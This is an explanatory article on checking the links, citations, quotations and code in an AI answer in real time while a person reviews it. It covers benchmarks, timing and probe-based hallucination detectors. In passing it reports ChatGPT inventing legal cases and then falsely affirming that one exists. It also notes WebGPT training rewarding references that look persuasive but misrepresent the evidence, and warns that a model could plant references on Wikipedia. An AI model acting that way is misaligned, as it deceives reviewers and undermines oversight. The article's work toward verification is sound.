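# Checking the links, citations, code references and quotations in an AI answer while a person reviews it

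## What it means to check one part of an answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers that mix correct and false statements in equally fluent prose. Some of the false material refers to things that don't exist, such as a scientific paper that nobody wrote, a web address that never led anywhere, or a function that a programming library lacks. Researchers call such material *hallucinated*. The person who reads an answer to accept, rate or correct it (the *reviewer*) can look these items up one at a time. Software called a *checking assistant* can look them up before the reviewer does and report what it finds. The model that produced the answer is the *writer model*.

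In this invented example, the manager of an outpatient clinic asks a model how to cut missed appointments and how to count them. The model's answer is below, with links in italics. Every name, source and figure in it is fictional, except for the language Python and its data library pandas.

> Text-message reminders are the cheapest way to cut missed appointments, and most clinics can start with a single message per visit. In 2019, patients in Norland missed 14% of their outpatient appointments, which cost the health service about 90 million crowns (*Ministry of Health, Outpatient Statistics 2019*).
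>
> The best evidence is a randomised trial of 6,200 patients in eleven clinics (Hale and Osei, "Text reminders and attendance in outpatient clinics", Journal of Clinic Management 12 (2018), 44–58). One reminder, sent two days ahead, lowered the share of missed appointments from 15% to 10%. A second reminder made no further difference.
>
> Forgetting is also the most common reason that patients give. Lindqvist, "Why patients stay away", Norland Medical Review 77 (2021), 301–315, interviewed 840 people who had missed a visit, and about half of them had forgotten it.
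>
> I suggest keeping the message short. The ministry's *guidance on patient messaging* is to "give the date, the place and one way to cancel, and leave out the reason for the visit". It also helps to sign the message with the clinic's name, because patients tend to ignore messages from unknown numbers.
>
> This script counts the missed visits in your booking file for each day of the week:
>
> ```python
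> import pandas as pd
> from visitstats import clean_status
>
> visits = pd.read_csv("bookings.csv")
> visits["status"] = clean_status(visits["status"])
> missed = visits[visits["status"] == "missed"]
> print(missed.groupby("weekday").size())
> ```
>
> The *visitstats package* turns the status codes of the common booking systems into plain words. If one day stands out, I suggest starting there.
>
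> I recommend a three-month trial on your two busiest days before you buy anything, recording the missed visits each week and comparing them with the same weeks last year. If the share has not fallen by at least three percentage points, I suggest looking at your opening hours and at how long patients wait for an appointment, since reminders do little for people who cannot come.

A *component* is a part of an answer that someone can check on its own. This answer has:

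- three links (the statistics, the guidance, the package page);
- two citations (Hale and Osei; Lindqvist);
- one quotation, from the ministry's guidance;
- a code sample with two package names and four calls to their functions;
- about ten stated facts, from the 14% to the claim that patients ignore unknown numbers.

Some of the text, such as the advice to run a three-month trial, fits none of these headings. The answer also leaves out whether patients must consent before the clinic may text them, which a clinic manager would want to know.

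### The procedure

Suppose the assistant checks the citation of the paper by Hale and Osei. It finds the citation in the text and marks where it starts and ends. It then searches a *record*, an outside source with which it can compare the component, for the title, authors and year. For a paper, the record is a bibliographic database. The assistant compares the result with the claim in the answer and returns *pass* if they agree, *fail* if they conflict, and *unknown* if the record is not enough to decide. On a fail, the reviewer sees a warning, or *flag*, beside the citation.

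*CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a procedure for physics references. A rule-based parser splits the citation into title, authors, year and identifiers, with a language model as a fallback where the rules fail. The program then searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, three large indexes of scholarly work, and keeps a candidate only if its title is close enough to the cited title, compared letter by letter. A second language model scores from 0 to 10 how well the candidate agrees with the citation. Two fixed thresholds turn the score into a label of exact, minor error or major error.

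So a check may well include a language model, but the model's task matters. In CiteCheck, the model compares two texts it is given, rather than relying on its memory of the paper. On held-out test references, this design scored 88.7 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that balances wrong flags against missed errors and averages over the labels. The best general-purpose model that judged the citations directly, with worked examples in its prompt, scored 5.8 points lower.

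### Judges, critics and a model's own word

Several other kinds of automatic help look similar to a component check and give the reviewer something different.

A judge model scores the answer as a whole. If it gives the clinic answer seven out of ten, the manager still does not know whether the guidance page exists. Judges do improve when they can look things up. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that read only the log of an AI agent's work with judges that could search the web, query the database or open the document that the agent had changed. Access to tools raised the F1 score by 0.13 on average, to 0.72 out of 1. That is decent evidence that consulting a record helps, but much error remains when a judge has to decide what to look up and then combine its findings into one verdict.

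A critic model writes free-form comments. It might write that eleven clinics are few for such a confident claim, which is useful and which no database could have supplied. But the comment may be wrong, and then the reviewer has one more text to check. The best-known example is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes its record as mixed, because it beat individual humans but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

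The easiest kind of help is to ask the model that wrote the answer whether it is right. Mata v. Avianca shows why this is no check. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made cases up. A colleague signed the brief without reading any of them. Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

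Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the main precedent, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was real. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. The timing of his question is less clear than most retellings suggest. In his affidavit of 25 May 2023, he implied that the reply had reassured him before he relied on the cases in court. In his declaration of 6 June, he said he had asked after the court's order of 4 May, by which time he strongly suspected the case was fake. Castel held the contradiction against him.

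On either account the reply was worthless as a check, because ChatGPT had not looked anything up. Whatever made "Varghese" a likely string of words also made "yes, it exists" a likely reply. ChatGPT would have given the same reply about a real case, so the reply could not help anyone tell whether this one was real.

Newer models that judge references from memory do better than chance, and sometimes much better. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of 2,526 references, found in September 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, with no tools, flagged 91% of the faulty references and 15% of the sound ones. The model was assessing references that someone else supplied, and that kind of assessment is easier to trust than a model's assessment of its own references. A model's memory also leaves out papers that appeared after its training data ended, and most of the models tested flagged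 too many of these.

### Existence, identity, support

Checking whether a reference is right means checking three things: that it exists (*existence*), that it is what the answer describes (*identity*), and that it supports the claim it is cited for (*support*).

The fake Varghese opinion contained its own citations, and Castel traced them one by one. One was to "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., 738 F.2d 1153", meaning page 1153 in volume 738 of the Federal Reporter's second series, the printed collection of federal appeal decisions. There is a real decision at that page, but it is Gibbs v. Maxwell House. The citation therefore passes a check for existence, because it leads to a case, but fails a check for identity, because the names don't match.

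Another citation, to In re Rimstat, 212 F.3d 1039, gives the correct name and location of a real case. The fake opinion relied on it for a point about how a bankruptcy suspends other proceedings, but the decision is about Rule 11 sanctions for attorney misconduct and doesn't discuss that subject. The citation therefore passes the checks for existence and identity but fails the check for support, which a reviewer can discover only by reading the decision.

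Avianca's lawyers had already made this distinction in their reply of March 2023. They could not locate most of the cases, and the few they found "do not stand for the propositions for which they are cited".

The same questions apply to other components. The link to the ministry's guidance may lead to a page, but that page may be last year's guidance on parking, and even the right guidance may not contain the advice. A package called visitstats may exist in the registry but do something unrelated to clinics. Each question takes more work than the last, from looking something up to comparing names to reading, and most reference checkers stop before the reading. Khajavi and colleagues deliberately leave out support, as do Kim and colleagues, who divide existence and identity into six tests that each come out true, false or not applicable. The tests check whether the DOI (digital object identifier,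 a publication's permanent registered number) leads anywhere, the title exists, the authors match, the venue is right, the fields are complete and the databases agree. One of their fault types pairs a genuine DOI with the details of another paper, so it passes on existence and fails on identity, as Holliday does.

People disagree about when a citation with wrong details still refers to a real source. The Varghese opinion also cited "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" at a page in the Federal Reporter where a different case appears. The Supreme Court did decide a case called Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines in 1996, so the citation could be a real case with the wrong page reference or an invented case with a real name. Kim and colleagues found that the answer to such questions changes which checking tool performs best, and that conferences have not agreed on a definition of a hallucinated citation.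 A checking assistant can avoid much of this disagreement by telling the reviewer which check the reference failed, for example "The case at this page has another name", which is more useful than "hallucinated".

### What makes a component checkable

The procedure has five requirements. The component needs clear boundaries in the text, or the assistant cannot find it. There must be an outside record that the writer model does not control. That record should be complete, meaning it holds every real item of its kind. The lookup must be quick, since the assistant has to finish before the reader reaches the component. The comparison must be clear enough that two careful people would give the same verdict.

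| Component | Clear boundaries | Outside record | Complete record | Cheap lookup | Unambiguous comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Yes | The web server | For today's pages; not for deleted ones | Yes | Mostly; some servers turn programs away |
| DOI | Yes | The DOI registries | Yes, for DOIs; many works have none | Yes | Yes for existence; titles need some tolerance |
| Court case | Usually | Printed reporters, court dockets, databases | Depends on court, period and subscription | Often, though some databases charge | Mostly; volume and page fix the place |
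| Package name | Yes | The package registry | For public packages; not for private ones | Yes | Yes |
| Quotation | Yes, if marked as one | The source, if the answer names it | If the full text is open | Fairly | Nearly; cuts and spelling cause doubt |
| Statistic | The number, yes; what it measures, often not | Scattered reports and tables | No | No; a search comes first | No; year, definition and rounding differ |
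| Recommendation | Blurred | None | – | – | No |
| Omission | None | None, unless someone supplies a checklist | – | – | – |

Further down the table, the demands stop being met one by one. A quotation meets nearly all of them if the answer names its source. If it doesn't, the record to check against is everything that anyone has ever written or said. The 14% figure for missed appointments in Norland looks as precise as a DOI, but another report may give 12% because it leaves out psychiatric clinics, and then neither figure refutes the other.

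A recommendation can contain checkable facts, but the advice to run a trial for three months cannot itself be checked, because no register lists the right length for a trial. Omissions are a bigger problem, because a check begins by finding a component in the text, and the missing sentence about consent is not there. Every link, citation and function call in the clinic answer could pass, and the manager could still break the law by following it. An answer's *coverage* is the share of its components that an assistant can check at all, and it does not count omissions.

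### "Not in the record, therefore invented"

Completeness needs more attention than the other conditions because people rely on it without noticing. For example, an assistant may search for a paper, find nothing, and report that the paper is fabricated. That conclusion follows only if the record contains every real paper of that kind and the search finds every paper in the record.

An assistant that treats "not found" as "invented" will flag some sound citations. Suppose a database holds 95 of every 100 real papers in a field, and a title search finds 98% of the papers in the database. Of 100 sound citations, the search will find about 93 and miss 7. The assistant will then raise seven *false alarms*, which are flags on components with nothing wrong with them. It would raise none if the database were complete and the search perfect.

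Some definitions treat a failure to find a source as proof that the citation is hallucinated. *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark for reference checkers, calls a citation hallucinated if one can find no authoritative source that matches all of its essential fields, such as title, authors, venue and year. Read literally, this means that a real paper in a small regional journal would count as hallucinated if the checker's databases didn't include it. Khajavi and colleagues likewise label a citation a major error if their program finds no similar publication. This did little harm in their test, because they built it from 982 references to works that they knew to be real and retrievable, 85% of them on the preprint server arXiv. Someone who runs the same program on a reference list full of old books and local reports has no guarantee that it can find them, even if they are real.

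In runs from May 2026, Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 run up to five database lookups per reference. The share of faulty references it caught rose from 84% to 97%, but the share of sound references it wrongly flagged also rose, from 41% to 48%. They report that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned nothing. They had included a sound reference in the benchmark only after finding its title in at least two databases, so the records existed and the model stopped searching too early. They also report that the machine-learning conference ICLR, which screened its 2026 submissions with an automatic reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, acknowledged a significant rate of false positives.

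The opposite mistake is to explain away every empty search. Schwartz looked for Varghese before it was exposed as fabricated and could not find it. "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get", he recalled thinking. He was right that his search was incomplete, because his firm's account with the research service Fastcase had limited access to federal cases. He should have marked the citation as unknown after that search, but he treated it as a pass. The citation placed Varghese in the Federal Reporter, so the case could hardly be unpublished, and anyone with the full set of volumes could have checked whether it was there.

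Castel settled it in two ways, and they differ in what they need. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case in 2019 confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. This is an argument from absence, and it holds because the clerk's register is complete for those years. Castel also looked up the docket number and the page in the Federal Reporter and found other cases at both. That argument needs no complete register at all. If something else already occupies the place that a citation names, the citation is wrong as it stands, whatever other databases may hold. (Even here some care is in order, since one of the pages that he checked held two short orders, and a hasty program might have seen only one of them.)

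An item should fail a check only if it is missing from a complete record or conflicts with what a record contains. If it is missing from an incomplete record, the result is unknown, and a useful report lists where the assistant looked.

A pass is reliable only if the record used for the check contains nothing false. In the Mata case, the counsel defending the lawyers mistakenly listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief. An index compiled from the citations in court filings would have included them as real cases.

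### Where the idea comes from

Researchers began attaching checkable evidence to model answers to help paid raters. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and save extracts from pages, along with each page's title and domain. Raters then compared two answers with these extracts beside them, so they could judge accuracy without doing their own research. Nakano and colleagues argued that it is much easier to judge whether sources support a claim than whether the claim is true, and easier to write an unambiguous procedure for it, which makes raters agree more often. They also recognized that their training rewarded the model for references that raters would find convincing, even if those references didn't represent the evidence fairly. And they warned that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference.

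*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations. The software let it quote only text that appeared in the page it had retrieved, so every quotation was exact. Raters didn't need to check that a quotation existed, but they still had to judge whether it supported the answer. They marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They gave both marks to 80% of answers on a set of factual questions and 67% on questions that called for an explanation. Menick and colleagues also found that, on questions that invite popular misconceptions, a genuine quotation could support a false answer.

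In both systems, the writer model chose the evidence for its own claims. A checking assistant searches the record with its own query, so the writer model can't pick a source that favors its claims, but the assistant may still find a bad source.

Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues at Microsoft Research named the wider activity in *Co-audit* (2023). A person writes a prompt, the model responds, and the person audits the response. They call this *co-audit* when a tool helps the person do the audit, whether or not the tool uses AI. It concerns one particular response, unlike benchmark tests, which rate a whole system. The first of their ten design principles is not to rely on the language model alone to audit itself, and their example is Schwartz. (Relying on a May 2023 press report, they say that he asked ChatGPT before filing, but his later declaration disputes that order.) Other principles are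 that outputs should cite reliable sources, that users' attention should be directed to the most likely errors, that tools people already use to check human work should be reused, and that a tool should save users at least as much time each week as it takes. Gordon and colleagues also warned that people may follow the tool when it is wrong, which they called *over-reliance*, or stop using it because checking takes too much effort.

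Google DeepMind's corresponding term is *rater assistance*. Jain and colleagues define it as giving human raters an AI assistant that can criticise or point out flaws in an output, or automate parts of the rating task. This covers both the critic and the component check. Their own assistant, which they tested on raters in several forms, mostly does component checks. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, picks out quotations, reasons about them and rates each claim before it rates the sentence.

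## Keeping pace with a reader

A warning about the paper by Hale and Osei is most useful if it appears beside the citation by the time the clinic manager gets there. If it appears a minute later, she may already have accepted the drop from 15% to 10% and begun to plan around it. "Real time" here means that the result of a check is ready when the reader reaches the component.

### The deadline

Suppose that the writer model produces *u* words per second, and that the reader starts with the first word that appears and reads *v* words per second. The model finishes word *w* after *w*/*u* seconds, and the reader arrives there after *w*/*v* seconds. A check on a component at word *w* can start at the earlier moment and must end by the later one, which leaves it

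> *w*/*v* − *w*/*u* = *w* (1/*v* − 1/*u*) seconds.

This is the component's *slack*. (A reader faster than the model just waits for the text, and the slack is zero.)

There is good evidence for the reading speed. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or just under four words per second. Most adults fall between 175 and 300 words per minute. The generation speed of 50 words per second is an assumption, but its exact value has little effect on the time available for checking. With a reading speed *v* of 4 words per second, there are 40 seconds to check a component at word 200 if the model writes 20 words per second, and 46 seconds if it writes 50. Even a faster model could not raise that above 50 seconds, because the reader reaches word 200 by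 then.

At these speeds, each word adds 0.23 seconds to the time available for a check. A check on a component at word 12 has about 2.8 seconds to finish before the reader gets there, and a 60-second check finishes in time only from about word 261. The clinic answer has about 315 words, so a one-minute check would finish in time only for the closing advice about a three-month trial, which contains almost nothing to look up.

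Some readers skim. At 12 words per second, each word adds only 0.063 seconds to the time available for checking. A check at word 12 has 0.8 seconds to finish, and one at word 200 has 12.7 seconds. The 60-second check finishes on time only from word 948 onward, in an answer three times as long as this one.

| Component of the clinic answer | Last word | Slack at 4 words per second | Slack at 12 words per second |
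|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the ministry's statistics | 47 | 10.8 s | 3.0 s |
| Citation of Hale and Osei | 77 | 17.7 s | 4.9 s |
| Citation of Lindqvist | 121 | 27.8 s | 7.7 s |
| Quotation from the guidance | 169 | 38.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Link to the visitstats package | 228 | 52.4 s | 14.4 s |

Twelve words per second is 720 words per minute, which is close to the worst case a designer has to plan for. Brysbaert reports an older estimate of 450 words per minute for skimming and 650 for scanning a page for a particular word. According to *Does reading speed matter?*, the fastest reading with comprehension confirmed in laboratories is no more than 800 words per minute, and it required a display that showed every word in the same spot so that the eyes didn't have to move.

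Ordinary readers are often slower than the average suggests. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, students under observation finished a textbook chapter in 34 minutes, while students at home took 69. A reader who stops to think about each claim gives the assistant even more time. But the formula fails when a reader skips ahead. If the manager scrolls straight to the script, the assistant has only the time she spends scrolling to check it, without the spare time shown in the table.

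The length of a component also affects the slack. The citation of Hale and Osei runs from word 61 to word 77, and the assistant can't search for it until it has the last word. If the flag should be visible when the manager starts reading the citation, the slack is 61/4 − 77/50, or 13.7 seconds instead of 17.7. The difference is small for the script. A type checker, which tests whether the calls in a piece of code fit together, needs all the lines, but the script is complete 47 seconds before she reaches its first line.

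Paid raters and editors usually open an answer that is already finished. Generation speed then no longer affects the slack, which becomes *w*/*v* plus the time the answer has been waiting. A few minutes' wait is enough for nearly any automatic check. Checks are harder to finish in time when an ordinary user reads along while the model writes.

### How long the checks take

Checking stated facts claim by claim through web search is the slowest kind of check. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) timed one such program, VeriScore, in *VeriFastScore*. For a typical answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore made 14 model calls to split the sentences into claims, 23 searches, and 23 model calls to judge the claims. The searches took 21.4 seconds on average and the model calls took 83.0, so the reviewer would wait about 104 seconds. The manager, reading four words per second, finishes the whole clinic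 answer in 79 seconds.

Their faster version splits the answer into claims and judges them in one step. It sends each sentence unchanged to the search engine, puts all the results into a single prompt with the answer, and has a small model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on VeriScore's output) list every claim with a verdict. On average, the searches took 13.5 seconds and the model took 9.5, for a total of 23 seconds. They report an overall speed-up of 6.6 times, but these averages give about 4.5. The model can't start until the answer is complete, so even the first claim isn't judged until the last sentence has been written. Rajendhran and colleagues say the delay is still a bottleneck for real-time use.

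The faster version is less accurate, which their headline figure doesn't show. Its scores for whole answers correlate well with VeriScore's, at 0.80. But it reached the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's individual claims, reached a different one on 18%, and left out 15%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a score for the whole answer, but they still affect a reviewer who looks at the mark beside one sentence. For now there is little to replace either program; *ElementCheck* (2026), which presents a newer checker, still includes both as baselines.

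Citation lookups are much quicker. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a web tool that returns a result for a single reference "within seconds". For a list, the tool starts checking one reference every 0.8 seconds, to stay within the databases' rate limits, and shows each result as it arrives. The time needed to check a link depends on someone else's server, so the designer's main decision is how long to wait for a response.

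Two recent methods look nothing up and are faster than any lookup. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses the writer model's internal state, and *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) uses the rarity of the model's words. The table compares the published times with the timing of the clinic answer, which the model completes after 6.3 seconds. The last column assumes that a checker that needs the whole answer starts then and takes its usual time.

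| Checker | Time | Basis of the figure | On time in the clinic answer, at 4 words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-rarity score of Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin | 0.139 ms per passage, or 10.5 ms if it must also find the names | Measured on an ordinary processor | Everywhere |
| Internal-state probe of Obeso and colleagues | Negligible while the model writes | Their description | Everywhere |
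| Citation lookup of Abbonato | Seconds per reference; starts 0.8 s apart in a list | Her description | From word 14, if a lookup takes 3 s |
| Detectors that generate five more answers and compare them | About 20 s per passage | Estimate by Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin | From word 106 |
| VeriFastScore | 23.0 s per answer | Average over 200 answers | From word 118 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, used by Obeso and colleagues to label names, dates and citations | About 45 s per answer | Their report, for answers of one to two thousand tokens | From word 206 |
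| VeriScore | 104.4 s per answer | Average over 200 answers | Nowhere |

### Meeting the deadlines

A checking assistant can gain most of the missing time by starting early and doing many things at once.

The program has to find the components while the text is still arriving. This is easy for a web address, which ends at a space or a bracket, and for a quotation, which ends at a quotation mark. A citation takes a little longer, because the program cannot tell that the page numbers were the last field until it reaches whatever comes next. Stated facts are the hardest. "A second reminder made no further difference" cannot usefully be searched for without the sentences before it, so the program has to wait for the full stop and then add the missing context.

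Each component then goes to the check for its type. Some components share a lookup. For example, the link to the ministry's guidance and the quotation from it need the same page, so the assistant should fetch it only once. Checking the quotation involves both the fetch and the comparison, so their combined time has to fit into the slack.

Twenty checks of two seconds each take forty seconds one after another, but two seconds if they run in parallel. VeriScore spends 83 seconds on 37 model calls, or about 2.2 seconds per call, and about 0.9 seconds on each search. If no claim had to wait for another, checking each one would take about 5.4 seconds: one call to extract it, one search and one call to judge it. That is fast enough for the ordinary reader in every row of the table of components, and for the skimmer in the last three rows. The 5.4 seconds is only an estimate from averages, and running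 the checks in parallel doesn't save money.

Outside services also limit how quickly checks can start. At one reference every 0.8 seconds, the last of 20 references starts about 15 seconds after the first, and the last of 50 starts after about 39. When checks have to queue, the natural order is by deadline. Running the check with the earliest deadline first will complete them all on time if they are all ready and that is possible, but this rule can do harm when they can't all finish on time.

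The assistant should move a check that can no longer meet its deadline to the back of the queue, because running it first can make other checks late. Suppose that, for the skimming reader, the first three components in the table all need one search service, which handles one request at a time and takes four seconds for each. The statistics link is complete after 0.9 seconds, and the reader reaches it at 3.9. If the assistant checks the link immediately, the result arrives at 4.9 seconds, a second late. The two citation checks then finish at 8.9 and 12.9 seconds, also late, because the reader passes the citations at 6.4 and 10.1. If the assistant leaves the link until last, the citation checks finish at 5.5 and 9.5 seconds, both on time.

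When the assistant doesn't have time to check everything, it should give priority to items that are likely to be wrong and would do serious harm if they were, as well as considering deadlines. A wrong function name in a script that will crash on the first run is less dangerous than an invented trial used to justify a budget.

A *cache*, a store of earlier results, removes some lookups. If the checker found the package pandas an hour ago, it doesn't need to look it up again. Some results stay valid longer than others. A DOI almost never disappears once registered, but a web page can change overnight, and a package name that was free yesterday may be taken today. A "not found" result should therefore expire sooner than a "found" result.

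### Slow outliers and late results

Average lookup times are a poor guide to whether an answer will be fully checked, because one slow lookup leaves a gap. If an answer has 20 checks and each has an independent 95% chance of being on time, all 20 will be on time in only about 36% of answers (0.95²⁰). To have everything ready in 95% of answers, each check would have to be on time 99.7% of the time. In practice, delays tend to occur together, for example when a database outage delays every citation. More than 36% of answers are then fully checked, but the rest have several gaps each.

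One remedy is to query two independent sources at once and use the first reply. If each is late 5% of the time, both are late 0.25% of the time, and the share of answers with all 20 results on time rises from 36% to 95%. But the first reply is enough only if it finds a match, since after an empty result the assistant still has to wait for the other source.

Faulty components are also slow to check for other reasons. Abbonato's tool queries Crossref first, and goes on to query Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex only if the match scores below 70 out of 100 or any field disagrees. A server that doesn't respond delays a link check until the request times out. Caches mostly hold popular, real items, so they are less likely to speed up checks on faulty ones. Late results will therefore include a disproportionate share of the faulty components, and an assistant that shows nothing until a check finishes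 will show nothing where a warning is needed.

A component that is still being checked needs its own visible mark, different from the mark for a pass. If the check doesn't finish within the waiting time, the verdict is "unknown", but the assistant can keep trying in the background and correct the mark later.

If a check passes late, the result can simply replace the waiting mark. If it fails late, the reader has moved on and won't see a flag three paragraphs up, so the flag has to appear somewhere the reader will still look, such as a short list beside the button for accepting the answer. When reviewers must press such a button, their decision is a second deadline for the check. A check of the whole clinic answer that takes 60 seconds is ready 66 seconds after the model starts writing. By then the manager has read the first 265 words, but she won't finish for another 13 seconds. She can still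 go back, though she may have to revise an opinion she has already formed.

The assistant could also delay the whole answer. Waiting 2.2 seconds before showing the first word allows five seconds to check a component at word 12, instead of 2.8. But every reader then waits for every answer, mainly so that the opening sentences can be checked. It seems better to hold back only the risky part, for example by withholding a script until the package lookup is done.

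### Reading the model's internal state

For the earliest components, and for deciding which components to check first, it would help to have a warning that costs almost nothing. Obeso and colleagues get one from a *probe*, a small classifier attached to a language model. For every *token* (a word or piece of a word), the model computes long lists of numbers called hidden activations on the way to its next prediction. The probe takes the list *h* from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and turns it into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated name, date, citation or the like:

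> *p* = σ(*a* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training sets only the weights *a* and the constant *b*. The score of an *entity* (a whole name or citation) is the highest *p* among its tokens. The probe adds almost no time because the model has to compute *h* anyway.

To train it, they needed answers in which each hallucinated entity carried a label. The training then minimised this loss:

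> *L* = (1 − ω) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(*y*ₛ, max *p* in *s*)

Here *y* is 1 for hallucinated and 0 otherwise, and BCE(*y*, *p*) = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The first sum runs over all tokens *i*. Tokens inside a labelled entity get the weight *c* = 10 and all others get 1, so that the many ordinary words don't outweigh the few that matter. The second sum runs over the entities *s* and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. If the model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, only the last digits are at fault, so the loss shouldn't penalize the probe for a low score on "born". During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and then increasingly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

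The usual measure for such a detector is *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty entity scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, the plain probe reached 0.87. A version with *LoRA adapters*, small trainable additions to the model's own layers, reached 0.90. The best-known alternative, *semantic entropy*, reached 0.71. It measures how much the meaning varies when the model writes the same passage ten times, which also makes it far slower. At a threshold that flags 10% of the sound entities, the adapter version caught 72% of the hallucinated ones, the plain probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%. Asking the models whether one of their own sentences contained a hallucination gave an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers.

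The adapters can also change what the model writes. With one version of them, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B won only 34% of comparisons with the original model. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions raised the win rate to 53%, with almost the same AUC.

All these figures measure agreement with labels produced by Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Obeso and colleagues tested the labelling by planting 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. It found 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. Natural hallucinations are probably harder to find than planted ones. A human checker agreed with the labels in 84% of a sample of 50. Random labelling errors would make the figures understate the probe's accuracy, but the figures could overstate it if the probe has learned the labeller's biases, such as a tendency to flag obscure entities. The labels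 also counted "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so a probe trained on them has learned to flag entities that the labeller couldn't verify as well as false ones.

Only someone who runs the writer model can attach a probe to it. For a closed model, the assistant can pass the finished text through an open model that has a probe, which requires an extra pass. Across five models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, this usually lowered AUC by 0.02 to 0.04. The probes did worse on text by the larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise what a large one gets right. They may therefore be less reliable on text by the much stronger models of late 2026.

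### Counting rare words

In an April 2026 preprint from the company Evolutionairy AI, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin describe a method that needs no model. It uses the long-known pattern that the *r*th most common word in a large text has a frequency close to *C*/(*r* + *q*)ˢ, where the constants *q* and *s* set the curve's shape. They found that this curve also fits the output of six current models from different companies. They built a table of word ranks from four billion tokens of Wikipedia. To score a token, the program compares its rank in that table with its rank in the passage. For example, "phosphorylation" has a global rank of about 45,000. If it is the third most frequent word in a paragraph, the ratio is 15,000, or nearly 14 bits, so the word stands out.

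A table lookup takes 2.6 microseconds per token, which is fast enough, but its accuracy is a problem. On FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries with errors marked by people, its AUC was 0.585, where 0.5 is chance. It did best, at 0.646, on names and things that the source article never mentioned, and was useless for errors such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. In a closer test on single entities, the result depended on what counted as an error. The AUC was about 0.37 when any entity that did not appear word for word in the article counted as unsupported. It rose to 0.62 only when errors were limited to people, organisations and places whose names shared no words with the article.

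For example, "Lindqvist" and "visitstats" in the clinic answer are rare strings whether or not they refer to anything. An invented trial with common author names and a title made of everyday medical words would not stand out.

### From cheap to costly checks

Neither method can establish whether a component is sound, even with better training. A probe measures something about the model that processes the text, so it has the same trouble with recent papers as a model that judges references from memory. It may also give a low score to a false belief that the training data repeated many times. Many errors connect real things incorrectly, such as the Varghese opinion's citation of the real Rimstat decision, so there is no invented entity to detect. Obeso and colleagues name this as the main limit of their approach.

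They also tried acting on the score alone. Llama-3.3-70B answered short factual questions and abstained whenever any token scored above 0.5. The accuracy of its answers rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it attempted fell from 76% to 19%. As a result, it correctly answered about 10 of every 100 questions, down from 21.

The scores are more useful for deciding what to look up first. Suppose an assistant has 100 entities to check, 10 of them hallucinated, and time to look up only some of them. If the adapter probe performs as it did in the tests, the 10% threshold selects about 7 of the hallucinated entities and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Looking up these 16 instead of all 100 would still catch most of the hallucinated entities, and the search would clear the sound ones before the reviewer sees a flag.

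If the score is weak, with an AUC of 0.585, the same threshold would select only about 16% of the faulty entities, slightly more than the 10% a random draw would select. This assumes that the scores of sound and faulty entities follow bell curves of equal width. However, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin report that on FRANK, sending a tenth of the cases to an expensive detector kept most of the accuracy of sending them all. They call this a preliminary observation on one benchmark, and because the score is so weak, a designer should look for a replication before relying on it.

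Even the good probe scores 3 of the 10 hallucinated entities below the threshold. If the assistant never looks up a low-scoring entity, that entity must stay marked as unchecked, because a low score doesn't show that it is correct. It also helps to send a few randomly chosen low-scoring components to the full check. Otherwise, the people who run the assistant have no way of finding out how many errors the probe misses.

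## Checking links

The three links in the clinic answer are easy to look up, but interpreting a web server's reply is harder than getting it.

### A request and its reply

Suppose the assistant checks the link to the ministry's guidance on patient messaging. The address contains a domain, which names the site, and a path, which names a page on it. The assistant first looks up the domain in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. If nobody has registered the domain, there is no server to request the page from.

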